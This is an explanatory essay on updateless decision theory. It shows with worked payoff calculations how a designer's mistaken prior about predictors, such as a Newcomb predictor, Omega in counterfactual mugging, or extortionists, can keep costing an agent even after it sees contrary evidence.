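# Mistaken designer beliefs about predictors and what they cost updateless agents

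## Newcomb's problem, policies and the designer's prior

An updateless agent follows whichever plan looked best under its initial beliefs, and keeps to that plan as it learns more. Philosophers and AI researchers developed the idea for situations in which somebody forecasts what an agent will do and pays it accordingly. Updateless agents tend to earn more in such situations than agents that reconsider at every step. But the plan can be no better than the initial beliefs, which the agent's builder has to supply. If the builder is wrong about the forecasters (how common they are, how accurate they are, or what they reward), the error may keep reducing the agent's earnings long after the agent has seen evidence of it.

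### Newcomb's problem

Most of the discussion goes back to Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses the following numbers. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, while box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor, meaning someone who forecasts an agent's choice and sets the payoffs accordingly, put the million in box B if and only if she expected the agent to take only that box. Her past forecasts were right 99% of the time. She has left, and box B is already full or empty.

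Causal decision theorists hold that an agent should choose the act with the best causal effects, and they therefore take both boxes. Nothing the agent does now can change the probability *p* that box B is full, so one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 in expectation and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is.

Evidential decision theorists take one box because they choose the act that would be the best news to hear about. Given one-boxing, box B is 99% likely to contain the million, so the expected payoff is $990,000. Given two-boxing, box B is 99% likely to be empty, so the expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000.

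Functional decision theory is Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal. The agent treats its choice as the output of a decision procedure and asks which output would lead to the best result. A good predictor has an accurate model of the procedure, so when the agent imagines a different output, it must also imagine a different prediction. The expected payoffs are the same as before, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so the agent one-boxes. The theory differs from evidential decision theory when a correlation doesn't involve any modelling of the agent. If a lesion caused both a taste for smoking and cancer, an evidential decision theorist might give up smoking because it would be evidence of cancer. A functional decision theorist would smoke, because the lesion doesn't result from a prediction of anyone's choices.

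Both camps expect one-boxers to leave richer. The usual reply from two-boxers is that the predictor has simply chosen to reward irrational people.

### When the observation is already in

Two variants press harder, because in them the agent knows the relevant facts before it acts.

Yudkowsky and Soares take the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem from Gary Drescher. The agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor fills box B if and only if she expects the agent to leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. An agent who sees the million in box B knows that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking only box B yields $1,000,000. Causal and evidential decision theorists both take the extra thousand, but people who would do so hardly ever find box B full.

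To see the size of the effect it helps to score whole policies, a policy being a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. There are two possible observations here and two actions, hence four policies. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, their expected payoffs before the agent looks are:

| On seeing box B full | On seeing box B empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
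| take B only | take both | $990,010 |
| take B only | take B only | $990,000 |
| take both | take both | $11,000 |
| take both | take B only | $10,010 |

The best policy has the agent leave behind $1,000 that it can see and could take for free. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and point out that the problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a dying traveller from the desert only if she expects the traveller to pay her $1,000 once safe in town. Many people who would take both boxes also think that the traveller should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an evidential decision theorist facing the transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold, which is an odd thing for a rational agent to want.

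The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who reviewed their paper in *On Functional Decision Theory*, disagrees. He grants that almost all one-boxers end up with $1 million and most two-boxers with $1,000, but he still holds that taking both boxes is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more. Both sides accept the figures in the table but disagree about whether they matter to someone who has already looked.

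Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case where an agent is asked to give up money and, unlike a one-boxer in Newcomb's problem, gets nothing in return. Omega, a stock character in this literature who forecasts perfectly and never lies, has tossed a fair coin. It came up tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100. Had it come up heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if the agent was the kind that hands over $100 on tails. The offer will never recur, so an agent that pays is $100 poorer in the only world it will ever see. Before the toss, however, the policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing was worth nothing. Causal and evidential decision theorists refuse when Omega asks, but the LessWrong reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* observes that before the toss they would have seen the value of agreeing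 to pay.

### Binding, and choosing without it

One solution is binding, or irrevocably fixing one's future actions. An agent that heard about Omega's game before the toss could sign a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it later refused to pay. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) argue that the ability to bind themselves can save perfectly rational agents from sure losses.

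In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) retells a case from Arntzenius and colleagues. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve in turn. Each piece is worth its size to her (1/2, 1/4 and so on), but if she accepts infinitely many she loses Eden, which lowers her total by 10. Accepting any given piece leaves her slightly better off, whatever she does about the others, so she accepts them all and finishes at 1 − 10 = −9. If she could have bound herself to stop after some large finite number, she would have eaten nearly the whole apple and stayed in Eden. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve reasons well and only lacks a useful ability. Meacham is more critical of standard decision theory. Under his alternative, cohesive decision theory, agents act as they would have wanted to bind themselves to act.

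He also separates two meanings of "binding". An agent might have an extra option, like the contract, that takes it straight to the result of a plan, or it might have unusual resolve, so that it carries out any plan it makes. Nesov's story excludes the contract, since the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed. The agent needs something closer to resolve, but it never had the chance to make the plan, so it has to work out what it would have planned and do that.

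Updateless choice turns this into a general rule. It needs a prior, which is the set of probabilities that serve to score policies before the agent observes anything. A judgement made from that standpoint is *ex ante*. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, write the score of a policy σ as

*U*(σ) = Σₒ *p*(σ → *o*) · *u*(*o*)

where *o* ranges over the possible outcomes, *p*(σ → *o*) is the probability under the prior that *o* comes about if the agent follows σ, and *u*(*o*) is the utility of *o*. An updateless agent follows the policy with the highest score, even where its current beliefs favour another action. An updateful agent instead picks, at each point, the action with the highest expected utility under its current beliefs.

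McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes the rule as an algorithm. Before receiving any input, the algorithm computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs and selects the mapping with the highest. When it receives input *X*, it returns the output that this mapping assigns to *X*. If it stores the selected mapping, it never has to calculate an expected utility again.

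In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) separate updatelessness from functional decision theory's unusual view of what depends on what, two ideas that are easily confused. In their notation, an updateless agent does not condition on its observations when it computes expected utility. They show that this alone explains one-boxing with transparent boxes. A causal decision theorist who dropped the conditioning and chose among policies would also take only one box.

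### Updateless agents still use what they see

An updateless agent responds to evidence, despite its name. Its policy takes observations as input, but the standard by which it judges its responses to them stays fixed.

Wei Dai, who first described the approach in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), illustrated it with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, an AI states a probability that the next ball will be red and earns a logarithmic score. The AI looks for the function from past draws to forecasts that has the best average score across all the orders in which the balls might come out, without ever revising a probability distribution over the urn's contents. That function is the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left, which gives 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. A Bayesian who updated after every draw would give the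 same forecasts.

Careful people have nevertheless made this misreading. Abram Demski, a researcher who works on updateless theories, had remarked that functional decision theory should do well by expected utility under the prior for the problem at hand. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill objected with a choice of sandwiches. Suppose someone's prior was that they prefer avocado to hummus, but they have since tasted both and found that they prefer hummus. Avocado has the higher expected utility under their prior, but they should plainly eat the hummus.

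Demski answered in the comments that this was the wrong thing to score. Finding that one likes avocado and finding that one likes hummus are separate states of information, and a policy can assign a different sandwich to each. If the prior gave a 70% chance that I prefer avocado, and a sandwich is worth 1 if I prefer it and 0 otherwise, then always choosing avocado has an expected value of 0.7, while choosing whichever I turn out to like has an expected value of 1. The updateless agent therefore picks the second policy on the basis of its prior, and eats the hummus when it finds that it prefers hummus.

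Demski added that choosing this way amounts to updating in the sandwich case but not in problems like the transparent boxes. This follows from writing a policy's score as a sum with one term for each observation *x*. Each term is the probability of *x* times the expected utility, given *x*, of the action the policy assigns to *x*. If the probability of *x* does not depend on the policy, and what follows *x* depends only on the action taken there, the agent can maximise each term separately. The probability of *x* is then the same for every action, so it does not affect which action is best, and the agent picks the one an updateful agent would have picked.

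Updateless and updateful agents with the same prior act differently only where the prior includes something that responds to the agent's policy, such as a predictor or a copy of the agent. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, for example, the probability of seeing a full box depends on what the agent would do on seeing one. In counterfactual mugging, the payment on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails. A person's taste in sandwiches doesn't respond to the agent's policy, so uncertainty about it doesn't make the two agents differ. The probabilities that the prior gives to things that do respond determine when an updateless agent will pass up money it can see.

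### Where the prior comes from

Somebody has to choose those probabilities, and in Dai's design it is the programmer, who codes the AI with a list of programs that the universe might be running, weights for them and a utility function over how they run. Dai later put it more bluntly in the comments: "do what my creator would want me to do". With enough time and computing power, the creator could write a giant table of the best output for every input the AI could ever receive, and the AI would return the entry for the input in front of it. The AI hands Omega the $100 because that entry maximised the creator's expected utility at the time of coding. The relevant beliefs are therefore the ones the creator held at that time. They make up the designer's prior, which the designer builds into the agent or uses to choose its policy. A July 2026 post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as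 commitment*, describes this kind of choice as something like cooperating with one's past self, though for an artificial agent the past self is, in effect, another person.

The designer may be wrong. When Yudkowsky and Soares compare theories, they consider only agents whose models accurately portray the situation, because an agent who thinks she is playing checkers when the game is chess reveals little about her skill at deciding. This is fair for their purpose, but a designer cannot assume that her own beliefs are accurate. MacAskill observes that the best theory for an agent to run depends on what the world is like. In a world where people burned followers of functional decision theory at the stake, he would hope his child followed any other theory. Demski's standard is consistent with this, since an updateless agent does as well as possible according to the probabilities in its prior,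 which does not guarantee that it does well according to the correct ones.

The question has some practical importance for AI because, as MacDermott and colleagues note, other agents can copy or inspect an AI system's code, and such systems may meet predictors far more often than people do. A designer who expects this could easily overestimate how common or accurate predictors are. She might treat people as predictors when their behaviour has nothing to do with the agent's policy, or credit real predictors with more accuracy than they have. She might also forget predictors who pay two-boxers more than one-boxers, as in Newcomb's Revenge. Macé and colleagues worry that the prior could also omit a relevant hypothesis because nobody had thought of it. One of their examples is an attitude to fairness that the other side in a negotiation turns out to hold.

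## Why evidence may not correct the designer's mistake

Experience corrects a wrong prior for most of what an agent has to learn, even if the agent is updateless. The exception is when an action earns rewards in worlds other than the one the agent is in. The designer's probabilities for those worlds then keep influencing the agent's choice, even after it has ruled those worlds out.

### What the mistake costs

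Let *U*(σ) be the score of policy σ under the designer's prior, as before, and let *V*(σ) be its score under the corrected probabilities, meaning those the designer ought to have used when she built the agent. The utilities are the same in both. The designer installs the policy σᴰ that maximises *U*. The cost of the mistaken prior is then

cost = max *V*(σ) − *V*(σᴰ)

where the maximum runs over all policies σ. The cost is never negative. It is zero if the installed policy also happens to be the best one under the corrected probabilities, so a designer can be badly wrong and pay nothing for it. Both terms are averages over every world that the corrected probabilities allow. The cost can therefore differ from what the agent loses in the one world it inhabits.

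### Errors that evidence corrects

Suppose an agent has to choose the quicker of two roads into town. The designer is 99% sure that the north road is quicker, and she is wrong. Before it sets out, the agent hears five independent traffic reports, each of which favours the quicker road with probability 3/4. All five favour the south road. A Bayesian who started with a 1% probability that the south road is quicker would now put the odds at 243 to 99 in its favour, a probability of about 71%, and would take it.

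The updateless agent also takes the south road, although it never revises the 1% prior that this road is quicker. Its policy specifies which road to take after five reports in favour of the south road, and that choice matters only in worlds where the agent hears those reports. Such worlds in which the south road is quicker have a prior weight of 0.01 × (3/4)⁵, or about 0.0024. Those in which the north road is quicker have a weight of 0.99 × (1/4)⁵, or about 0.0010, so the better policy is to take the south road after hearing those reports.

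As in the sandwich case, if the action taken after an observation *x* changes payoffs only in worlds that produce *x*, the updateless agent responds to *x* as an updateful agent would. The updateless agent weights each world *w* by its prior probability times the likelihood of *x* in that world, *p*(*w*) · *p*(*x* | *w*), so enough evidence outweighs a poor prior.

Sterkenburg and de Heide, who work on the theory of Bayesian learning, mention well-known results on the "merger of opinion", according to which the specific prior does not matter too much. But these results require the prior to give the truth some weight from the start. If the designer had been 100% sure of the north road, no number of reports would have swayed either agent.

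### Errors that survive the evidence

In the comments on his essay *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Abram Demski gives an example of an agent that learns under one assumption and fails to learn under another, with the same prior and the same evidence. The designer of a very powerful AI doesn't know whether people ultimately value puppies or rainbows, and gives each hypothesis 50%. Rainbows are easier to make, so filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value them, while filling it with puppies is worth 90 if people value puppies. Anything people don't value is worth nothing. The AI will find out which hypothesis is true before it acts.

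| Policy | Score if each hypothesis counts only its own world | Score if each hypothesis counts both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what they turn out not to value | 0 | 95 |

An updateless AI whose prior slightly favours rainbows can still make puppies when it learns that people want them, as the middle column shows. In the right-hand column, the rainbow hypothesis also assigns value to rainbows in the world where people want puppies, and the puppy hypothesis likewise assigns value to puppies in the world where people want rainbows. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors". The AI then makes rainbows even after discovering that people value puppies, because doing so scores well under the half of its prior that it has just found to be false.

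To see why the evidence has no effect, compare two actions after observation *x* when the choice also changes payoffs in worlds that do not produce *x*. The gain in score from taking one action instead of the other is

*p*(*x*) · (expected gain given *x*) + Σ *p*(*w*) · (gain in *w*)

where the sum runs over the worlds *w* that do not produce *x*. Evidence works on the first term in the usual way. In the second term each world counts with its prior probability, however sure the agent has become that the world isn't actual. The agent's current probability for *w* does not occur in the expression at all. Further observations can even make matters worse. The factor *p*(*x*) is the prior probability of the agent's entire history, which falls as the history grows longer and more specific, while the second term need not fall with it.

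*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor, splits the second term into an action's effects on the past, as when a predictor has already filled a box, and its effects on other branches, as in counterfactual mugging. Diffractor also adds a correction for cases where the earlier self expected the later self to misjudge the value of an early commitment.

Worlds can be linked in this way without anyone announcing a forecast. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game with the same structure as counterfactual mugging, in which a player does better by keeping her card secret. If she showed every low card, hiding a card would reveal that it was high. So when she holds a low card, she hides it for the sake of deals in which she would have held a high one.

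### The same coin every week

Demski describes a repeated version of counterfactual mugging. Omega asks the agent for $100 every week, always because of the same coin toss, which landed tails. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have simulated how the agent behaves on tails and paid the agent $10,000 for every week in which the simulated agent gave up its $100. Demski assumes that each dollar is worth the same to the agent and that the agent discounts later weeks, which keeps the totals finite.

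Let *h* be the prior probability of heads. Paying in a given week adds

*h* × $10,000 − (1 − *h*) × $100

to the policy's score, before discounting. This is positive if *h* is greater than 100/10,100, or 1/101. Discounting shrinks a week's gain and loss by the same factor, so the threshold is the same in week 500 as in week 1. Above it, the best policy is to pay every time. Below it, the best policy is never to pay, and policies of paying in some weeks only fall in between. By week 500 the agent has had 499 earlier visits to confirm that the coin landed tails, and they make no difference.

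Now suppose the designer built the agent on *h* = 1/2 when the right figure was 1/1,000. The agent pays every week. The designer expected this to earn $4,950 a week on average, but by the corrected probabilities it earns 0.001 × $10,000 − 0.999 × $100, which is a loss of $89.90. Refusing would have earned nothing and lost nothing, so the cost of the mistaken prior is $89.90 a week. Other combinations come out as follows:

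| Designer's figure for heads | Corrected figure | Installed policy | Cost per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | pay | $0 |
| 1/2 | 1/50 | pay | $0 |
| 1/2 | 1/1,000 | pay | $89.90 |
| 1/1,000 | 1/2 | refuse | $4,950 |

In the second row, the designer is wrong by a factor of 25, but the error costs nothing because both figures are above 1/101. The last row shows that distrust can be expensive too. With these payoffs, giving the heads branch too much weight never costs more than $100 a week, but giving it too little can cost almost $10,000.

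Whether having the coin examined would help the agent depends on the prior the designer gave it. Suppose she gave 90% to a fair coin and 10% to a coin that lands heads once in 1,000 tosses. A reliable expert reports on the coin whichever way it lands, and Omega's simulation includes the report. If the report is "biased", the agent refuses. The fair-coin worlds still have their 90%, but the report in those worlds would have been "fair", so no reward in them depends on what the agent does after hearing "biased". Only the biased-coin worlds still matter to the decision, and in those tails outweighs heads by 999 to 1.

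If the designer took for granted that the coin was fair, her prior contains no link between the expert's report and the chance of heads, so the agent keeps paying after hearing the report. Seeing that the coin landed tails doesn't correct the mistake, whether or not the prior contains that link, because the reward on heads depends on what the agent does after seeing tails.

An agent that always pays Omega can still refuse to pay a swindler. In the discussion under *Counterfactual Mugging*, one commenter posed as Omega and asked every reader for $100. Another answered, "I don't believe you." Nesov's position there is that one commits to paying in exactly the situation he described, not to paying anyone who asks. Evidence that the visitor is an impostor is a different observation, and the policy specifies a separate response to it. If the prior assigns no reward in any world to paying after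 such evidence, the payment is a pure loss and the agent keeps its money.

The agent may refuse to pay a genuine visitor even if its prior gives such visitors some probability. If the coin is fair, each genuine request has an equally likely counterpart on heads, worth $10,000, while paying costs $100 whether or not the request is genuine. The agent therefore pays a dubious visitor only if, by its prior, more than 1 in 100 such requests are genuine.

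### Three kinds of error

The designer's beliefs about predictors affect a policy's score through *p*(σ → *o*), the probability that policy σ leads to outcome *o*. She can get this probability wrong in three ways.

She may put the wrong weights on possibilities she knows about, as with the biased coin. In *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, the LessWrong user MBlume asks where the 1/2 in the usual calculation comes from, and changes the story so that it is no longer obvious which probability to use. An urn holds a red or a blue marble. If it is red, Omega may give the agent 1,000 units of utility, and if it is blue, Omega asks for 1,000. The agent has studied the marble's colour for years, and its estimate has gone up and down. Omega then shows it prices from a prediction market on the colour, which the agent had never heard of. The stakes are equal, so paying is worthwhile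 only if the probability of red is above 1/2. An agent that freezes its estimate when it is 0.51 will pay, while one that freezes it at 0.49 will refuse. An error that small loses only 20 units per round on average, but a designer who picks a bad moment could be much further off.

She may also be wrong about what the predictor responds to. Suppose the coin is fair, but Omega pays everyone $10,000 on heads, whatever they do on tails. The installed policy of paying then earns $4,950 a week on average, while refusing would earn $5,000, so the mistake costs $50 a week. Even the average earnings of a thousand such agents would not reveal the mistake, because they would match the designer's forecast. An agent on the tails branch never sees what Omega does on heads, and it can use indirect evidence only if the prior included an Omega that pays everyone.

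Finally, the prior may leave out a possibility entirely, which Macé and colleagues think can happen to any agent with limited resources. *Embedded Agency* argues that updateless choice, which defers to an earlier self, makes sense only if that self could foresee all possible situations. A textbook Bayesian prior is assumed to cover them all, but a real agent has to be able to think of new possibilities, and then its earlier self didn't know enough to make all the decisions. Adding hypotheses later is hard to do well even for agents that update. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that one existing proposal for doing so loses the guarantee that the agent's beliefs will merge with the true hypothesis, and they offer a different version to restore it.

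If the designer listed the true hypothesis but gave it a poor weight, the agent may still respond to the right kind of evidence, as the agent with the expert's report did. If she never thought of that hypothesis, she chose every entry in the policy without regard to it.

### Whether a broader prior would help

Demski argues that the designer would make things worse by choosing a prior so broad that nothing is missing.

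Thought experiments usually give the agent a prior that matches the problem exactly. In reality, he points out, an agent would have to learn that it faces a counterfactual mugging, which it can do only if its prior also covers a great many other worlds. The standard example is the Solomonoff prior, which spreads probability over all computable hypotheses and favours simpler ones. It gives non-negligible weight to many bizarre worlds. Some of these will contain beings that reward the agent for what it does here, such as Demski's lizards, who like agents that update. An updateful agent can ignore the lizards once it sees that it lives on Earth, but an updateless agent goes on taking their rewards into account. The broad prior an agent needs in order to learn therefore also includes hypotheses that prevent an updateless agent from learning.

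One commenter replied that the odd worlds might cancel out, with as many punishing a given action as rewarding it. Demski admitted that he had overstated his case, but he still doubts that everything cancels. He expects that an agent with a broad prior that wasn't designed with this problem in mind will often respond more to imaginary branches than to its own. This weaker claim seems right, because a broad prior doesn't guarantee exact cancellation, and evidence won't reduce any imbalance that remains.

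Wei Dai disagreed more fundamentally, asking why this should be a special problem for updateless agents. An ordinary Bayesian could also start out convinced that a god who never intervenes will reward people after death for not eating apples, and then go without apples for life. A reasonable prior gives such gods little weight, and Dai asked why it wouldn't solve the problem in both cases. He saw the difficulty as a philosophical question about what our priors should be, rather than a problem with learning, and found nothing wrong with how the updateless agent behaves in the weekly mugging. Another commenter thought the weekly mugging was no different from a single visit at which Omega asks for a recurring payment.

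Demski answered that the updateful agent has more ways to avoid this kind of mistake. Evidence can lower the probability of the apple-hating god, a preference for simple hypotheses helps keep the probability of such gods low, and people can correct the agent's estimates of what its actions are worth. None of this helps much against the lizards, because only their prior probability matters to an updateless agent. He conceded that the weekly mugging mostly persuades people who already agree with him.

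Dai has the stronger argument about the weekly mugging as Demski describes it. The coin is fair, so the prior costs the agent nothing, and the hundredth payment is as sensible as the first. Anyone who finds it foolish is objecting to updateless choice itself. But as Demski puts it, a "prior reason" for an action is not yet a "good reason". Dai's reply to the lizards relies on the agent having a reasonable prior, and a designer cannot count on having given it one.

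The difference is harder to judge if Omega uses a binary digit of π instead of a coin. A designer might well give each value a probability of 1/2, but only because they haven't calculated the digit. The agent can calculate it in the first week, prove that the rewarding branch was never possible, and still pay every week from then on.

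## Overestimating how common or accurate predictors are

A designer can overestimate how accurate predictors are, how many supposed predictors are genuine, or how much their forecasts depend on her agent's policy rather than on a fixed trait such as nationality or DNA. With the usual payoffs in Newcomb's problem, none of these mistakes costs more than $1,000 per game, provided the forecasts are no worse than chance. For an agent that refuses to pay ransom, the same mistakes can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

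### How accurate a predictor has to be

Let *M* be the prize that box B may hold, *K* the sure sum in box A and *q* the predictor's accuracy. One-boxing is worth *qM* on average, and two-boxing is worth (1 − *q*)*M* + *K*. One-boxing is therefore the better policy if

*q* > (*M* + *K*) / 2*M*

At the usual stakes, the right-hand side is 50.05%. Lewis (1979) gave the same figure in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* and called it "not a very high standard". He would take both boxes however good the predictor was, but he argued that another person in the same predicament, though a poor replica of oneself, could be reliable enough to raise the problem.

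In Newcomb's problem, a designer who assumes the predictor is 99% accurate when it is only 60% accurate still installs the right policy, one-boxing, so her mistake costs nothing. If the predictor only tosses a coin, one-boxing yields an average of $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000, so the mistake costs $1,000.

One-boxing requires a more accurate predictor when the prize is smaller relative to the sure sum. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that a prize ten times the sure sum requires 55% accuracy. If the prize is three times the sure sum, the threshold rises to 66.7%.

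Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, used that last ratio in experiments with real money. Box A held $1, and box B held $3 or nothing. They told participants that an AI system had predicted their choice, but did not say how accurate it was. No algorithm actually made any predictions. In their second study, 42–45% of these participants took only box B, compared with 15% of those told that a random device determined its contents. On average, the participants told about the AI put its accuracy at about 62%. At that accuracy, the expected payoff is $1.86 for one-boxing and $2.14 for two-boxing, so the average belief did not justify one-boxing even under evidential decision theory.

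One-boxers and two-boxers gave the AI similar ratings, so inflated beliefs about its accuracy are not the whole explanation for one-boxing. Ignorance of AI doesn't seem to explain it either, since participants with higher AI literacy were more likely to one-box. Every one-boxer gave up $1, which is a quarter of what a two-boxer earns when box B is full and all of what a two-boxer earns when it is empty. Overall, one-boxing lowered earnings by 10.7% to 42.9%, depending on what the AI "predicted".

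### Misreading a track record

A designer who has data on a predictor can still overestimate it. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom Neal quotes, at first thought that nearly everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could forecast two-boxing every time and be right in about 90% of cases. Lewis avoids this error by averaging the accuracy for people who take the $1,000 and the accuracy for people who leave it. Stalnaker's predictor is right about every two-boxer and wrong about every one-boxer, so its average is 50%, just below the threshold. A designer who looked only at the 90% would install one-boxing, and her agent would get nothing instead of $1,000.

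A predictor's track record may also come from people unlike the agent. Neal discusses a story about an oracle, Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time and asks one contestant a single question, whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. He then supposes that she used to be a military intelligence officer. Cassandra could be right about 99% of philosophy students without any skill at predicting the few who come from military intelligence. A new kind of AI agent is in much the same position if the predictor's record comes from humans.

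Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, expresses the threshold in terms of how much more the predictor knows about the agent than the agent knows about itself. His Omega has all the agent's data and more. It works out a probability ω that the agent will one-box, and fills box B with that probability. Let *p* be the agent's own probability that it will one-box, and σ² the variance of ω by the agent's lights. Then the agent expects at least as much from one-boxing if and only if

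*K*/*M* ≤ σ² / (*p*(1 − *p*))

The right-hand side is 0 if Omega knows nothing extra, and close to 1 if Omega is nearly certain of the choice. If the agent gives itself even odds and thinks Omega is equally likely to have arrived at 45% or 55%, the right-hand side is 0.0025/0.25, or 0.01. That is enough for a $1,000,000 prize, where *K*/*M* is 0.001, but far too little for a $3,000 prize, where *K*/*M* is 1/3. The average accuracy used in Lewis's test is 50.5% here, and the test gives the same two answers.

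### How many supposed predictors are genuine

Some of the supposed predictors may be unresponsive opponents, whose behaviour does not depend on the agent's policy. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, overestimating the share of genuine predictors is equivalent to overestimating accuracy. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, model a predictor with 75% accuracy as one that simulates the agent half the time and otherwise fills box B at random. One-boxing is then worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000. The figures would be the same if half the predictors always simulated the agent and the other half always tossed a coin.

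With transparent boxes the calculation changes a little. Compare the policy of taking only box B when it is full with the policy of taking both boxes when it is full. Either way the agent takes both if box B is empty. Against a genuine predictor of accuracy *q*, the first policy is worth *qM* + (1 − *q*)*K* and the second (1 − *q*)*M* + *K*, so one-boxing gains

(2*q* − 1)*M* − *qK*

Against a coin-tosser, box B is full half the time whatever the policy, and the one-boxer then leaves *K* behind. One-boxing therefore loses *K*/2 on average. If a share *g* of the supposed predictors are genuine, one-boxing is better when

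*g* · [(2*q* − 1)*M* − *qK*] > (1 − *g*) · *K*/2

The table below uses *K* = $1,000 and *q* = 0.99. Its last column gives the cost to a designer who thinks half of the supposed predictors are genuine when only 1 in 100 is.

| Prize in box B | Gain against a genuine predictor | Break-even share of genuine predictors | Cost of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $979,010 | 0.05% | $0 |
| $100,000 | $97,010 | 0.5% | $0 |
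| $10,000 | $8,810 | 5.4% | $406.90 |
| $3,000 | $1,950 | 20.4% | $475.50 |

With a prize of $1,000,000, one genuine predictor among nearly 2,000 impostors is enough to justify one-boxing. The designer has overestimated the share of genuine predictors fiftyfold, but she would have installed the same policy if she had known the true share. With a prize of $3,000, the same mistake loses almost half of the sure $1,000 at every encounter. Philosophers usually discuss the $1,000,000 version, which makes one-boxing look less vulnerable to this kind of error than it is when the prize is smaller.

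Lower accuracy raises the break-even share further. If genuine predictors are right only 80% of the time, it rises from about 20% to 33% for the $3,000 prize.

An agent that can recognise the impostors avoids the loss, because its policy can treat them differently from real predictors, as it does with a swindler who poses as Omega.

### An agent that never pays ransom

The argument for refusing to pay ransom resembles the argument for one-boxing. Extortion takes effort and carries risk, so an extortionist who foresees a refusal will look for another victim. A designer might therefore build an agent that never pays.

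Suppose the ransom is $100,000 and a carried-out threat costs the agent $1,000,000. A share *g* of extortionists are perfect predictors, who attack only agents that would pay. The others attack every agent and always carry out the threat if the agent refuses. An agent that pays loses $100,000 to every extortionist. An agent that refuses loses nothing to the predictors and $1,000,000 to each of the others, for an average loss of (1 − *g*) × $1,000,000 per extortionist. Refusal is the better policy only if *g* is greater than 90%.

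If the designer believes that 99% of extortionists are predictors, she expects refusing to cost an average of $10,000 per extortionist, compared with $100,000 for paying. If the true share is 50%, refusing costs an average of $500,000, so her mistaken belief makes her agent lose $400,000 more per extortionist than it would have lost by paying.

The break-even share is 1 minus the ratio of the ransom to the loss, so a smaller ransom raises it. For a ransom of $10,000, it is 99%.

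These figures also assume that the predictors never err. If they have accuracy *q*, and every extortionist is a predictor, a refusing agent suffers an attack with probability 1 − *q* and a paying agent with probability *q*. Refusal is then better only if

(1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 < *q* × $100,000

or *q* > 10/11, about 91%. A predictor that is right 80% of the time easily justifies one-boxing for a million dollars, but extortionists that are right 80% of the time do not justify refusing this ransom.

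If the predictors are perfect, every demand that reaches a refusing agent comes from an extortionist whose behavior its policy did not affect. The agent can work this out and still refuses, just as it pays Omega after seeing the coin land tails.

However, a designer should also count as predictors extortionists who don't run sophisticated simulations. A gang that reads in the news which firms have refused to pay, and avoids them, is responding to the policy, though only after the first few refusals. The relevant figure here is the share of extortionists who respond to the policy, which could be well above the share with any real forecasting skill.

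### Predictors that go by traits

A forecast can be accurate without depending on the agent's policy. Neal shows how someone could make such forecasts with ordinary statistics. In one example, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% would one-box, and 20% belong to a group in which 55% would. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 14% of the larger one. It is then right about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers, far above the 50.05% threshold, without examining anyone's reasoning.

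Neal argues that people should take both boxes when facing such a predictor. He uses an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which box B contains $1 million for everyone if most of the population would one-box and is empty for everyone otherwise. Participants know that, say, 80% of people make the same choice, but not which choice it is. A participant who thinks she is typical will expect the million if she one-boxes, since most people probably choose as she does. But whatever the majority chooses, two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers.

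He then imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where the predictor may rely on church membership, library records or what people order in restaurants. Suppose it simply fills box B for Norwegians, because most Norwegians have one-boxed in the past. A Norwegian who one-boxes to secure the million overestimates the predictor. The million would have been there anyway, and she could have left with $1,001,000 by taking both boxes.

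Evidential decision theorists need not accept this. Neal cites the philosopher Arif Ahmed's reply to a similar argument about a gene. Ahmed argues that people's choice is a symptom of what is in the box before they learn which variant they carry, but not afterwards, so different choices may be rational at the two times. The same dispute arises over how to interpret the term *p*(σ → *o*) in a policy's score. With a trait predictor that is 99% accurate, one-boxing scores $979,000 higher than two-boxing if the term means the probability of *o* given the news that the agent follows σ, but $1,000 lower if it means the probability of *o* were the designer to install σ.

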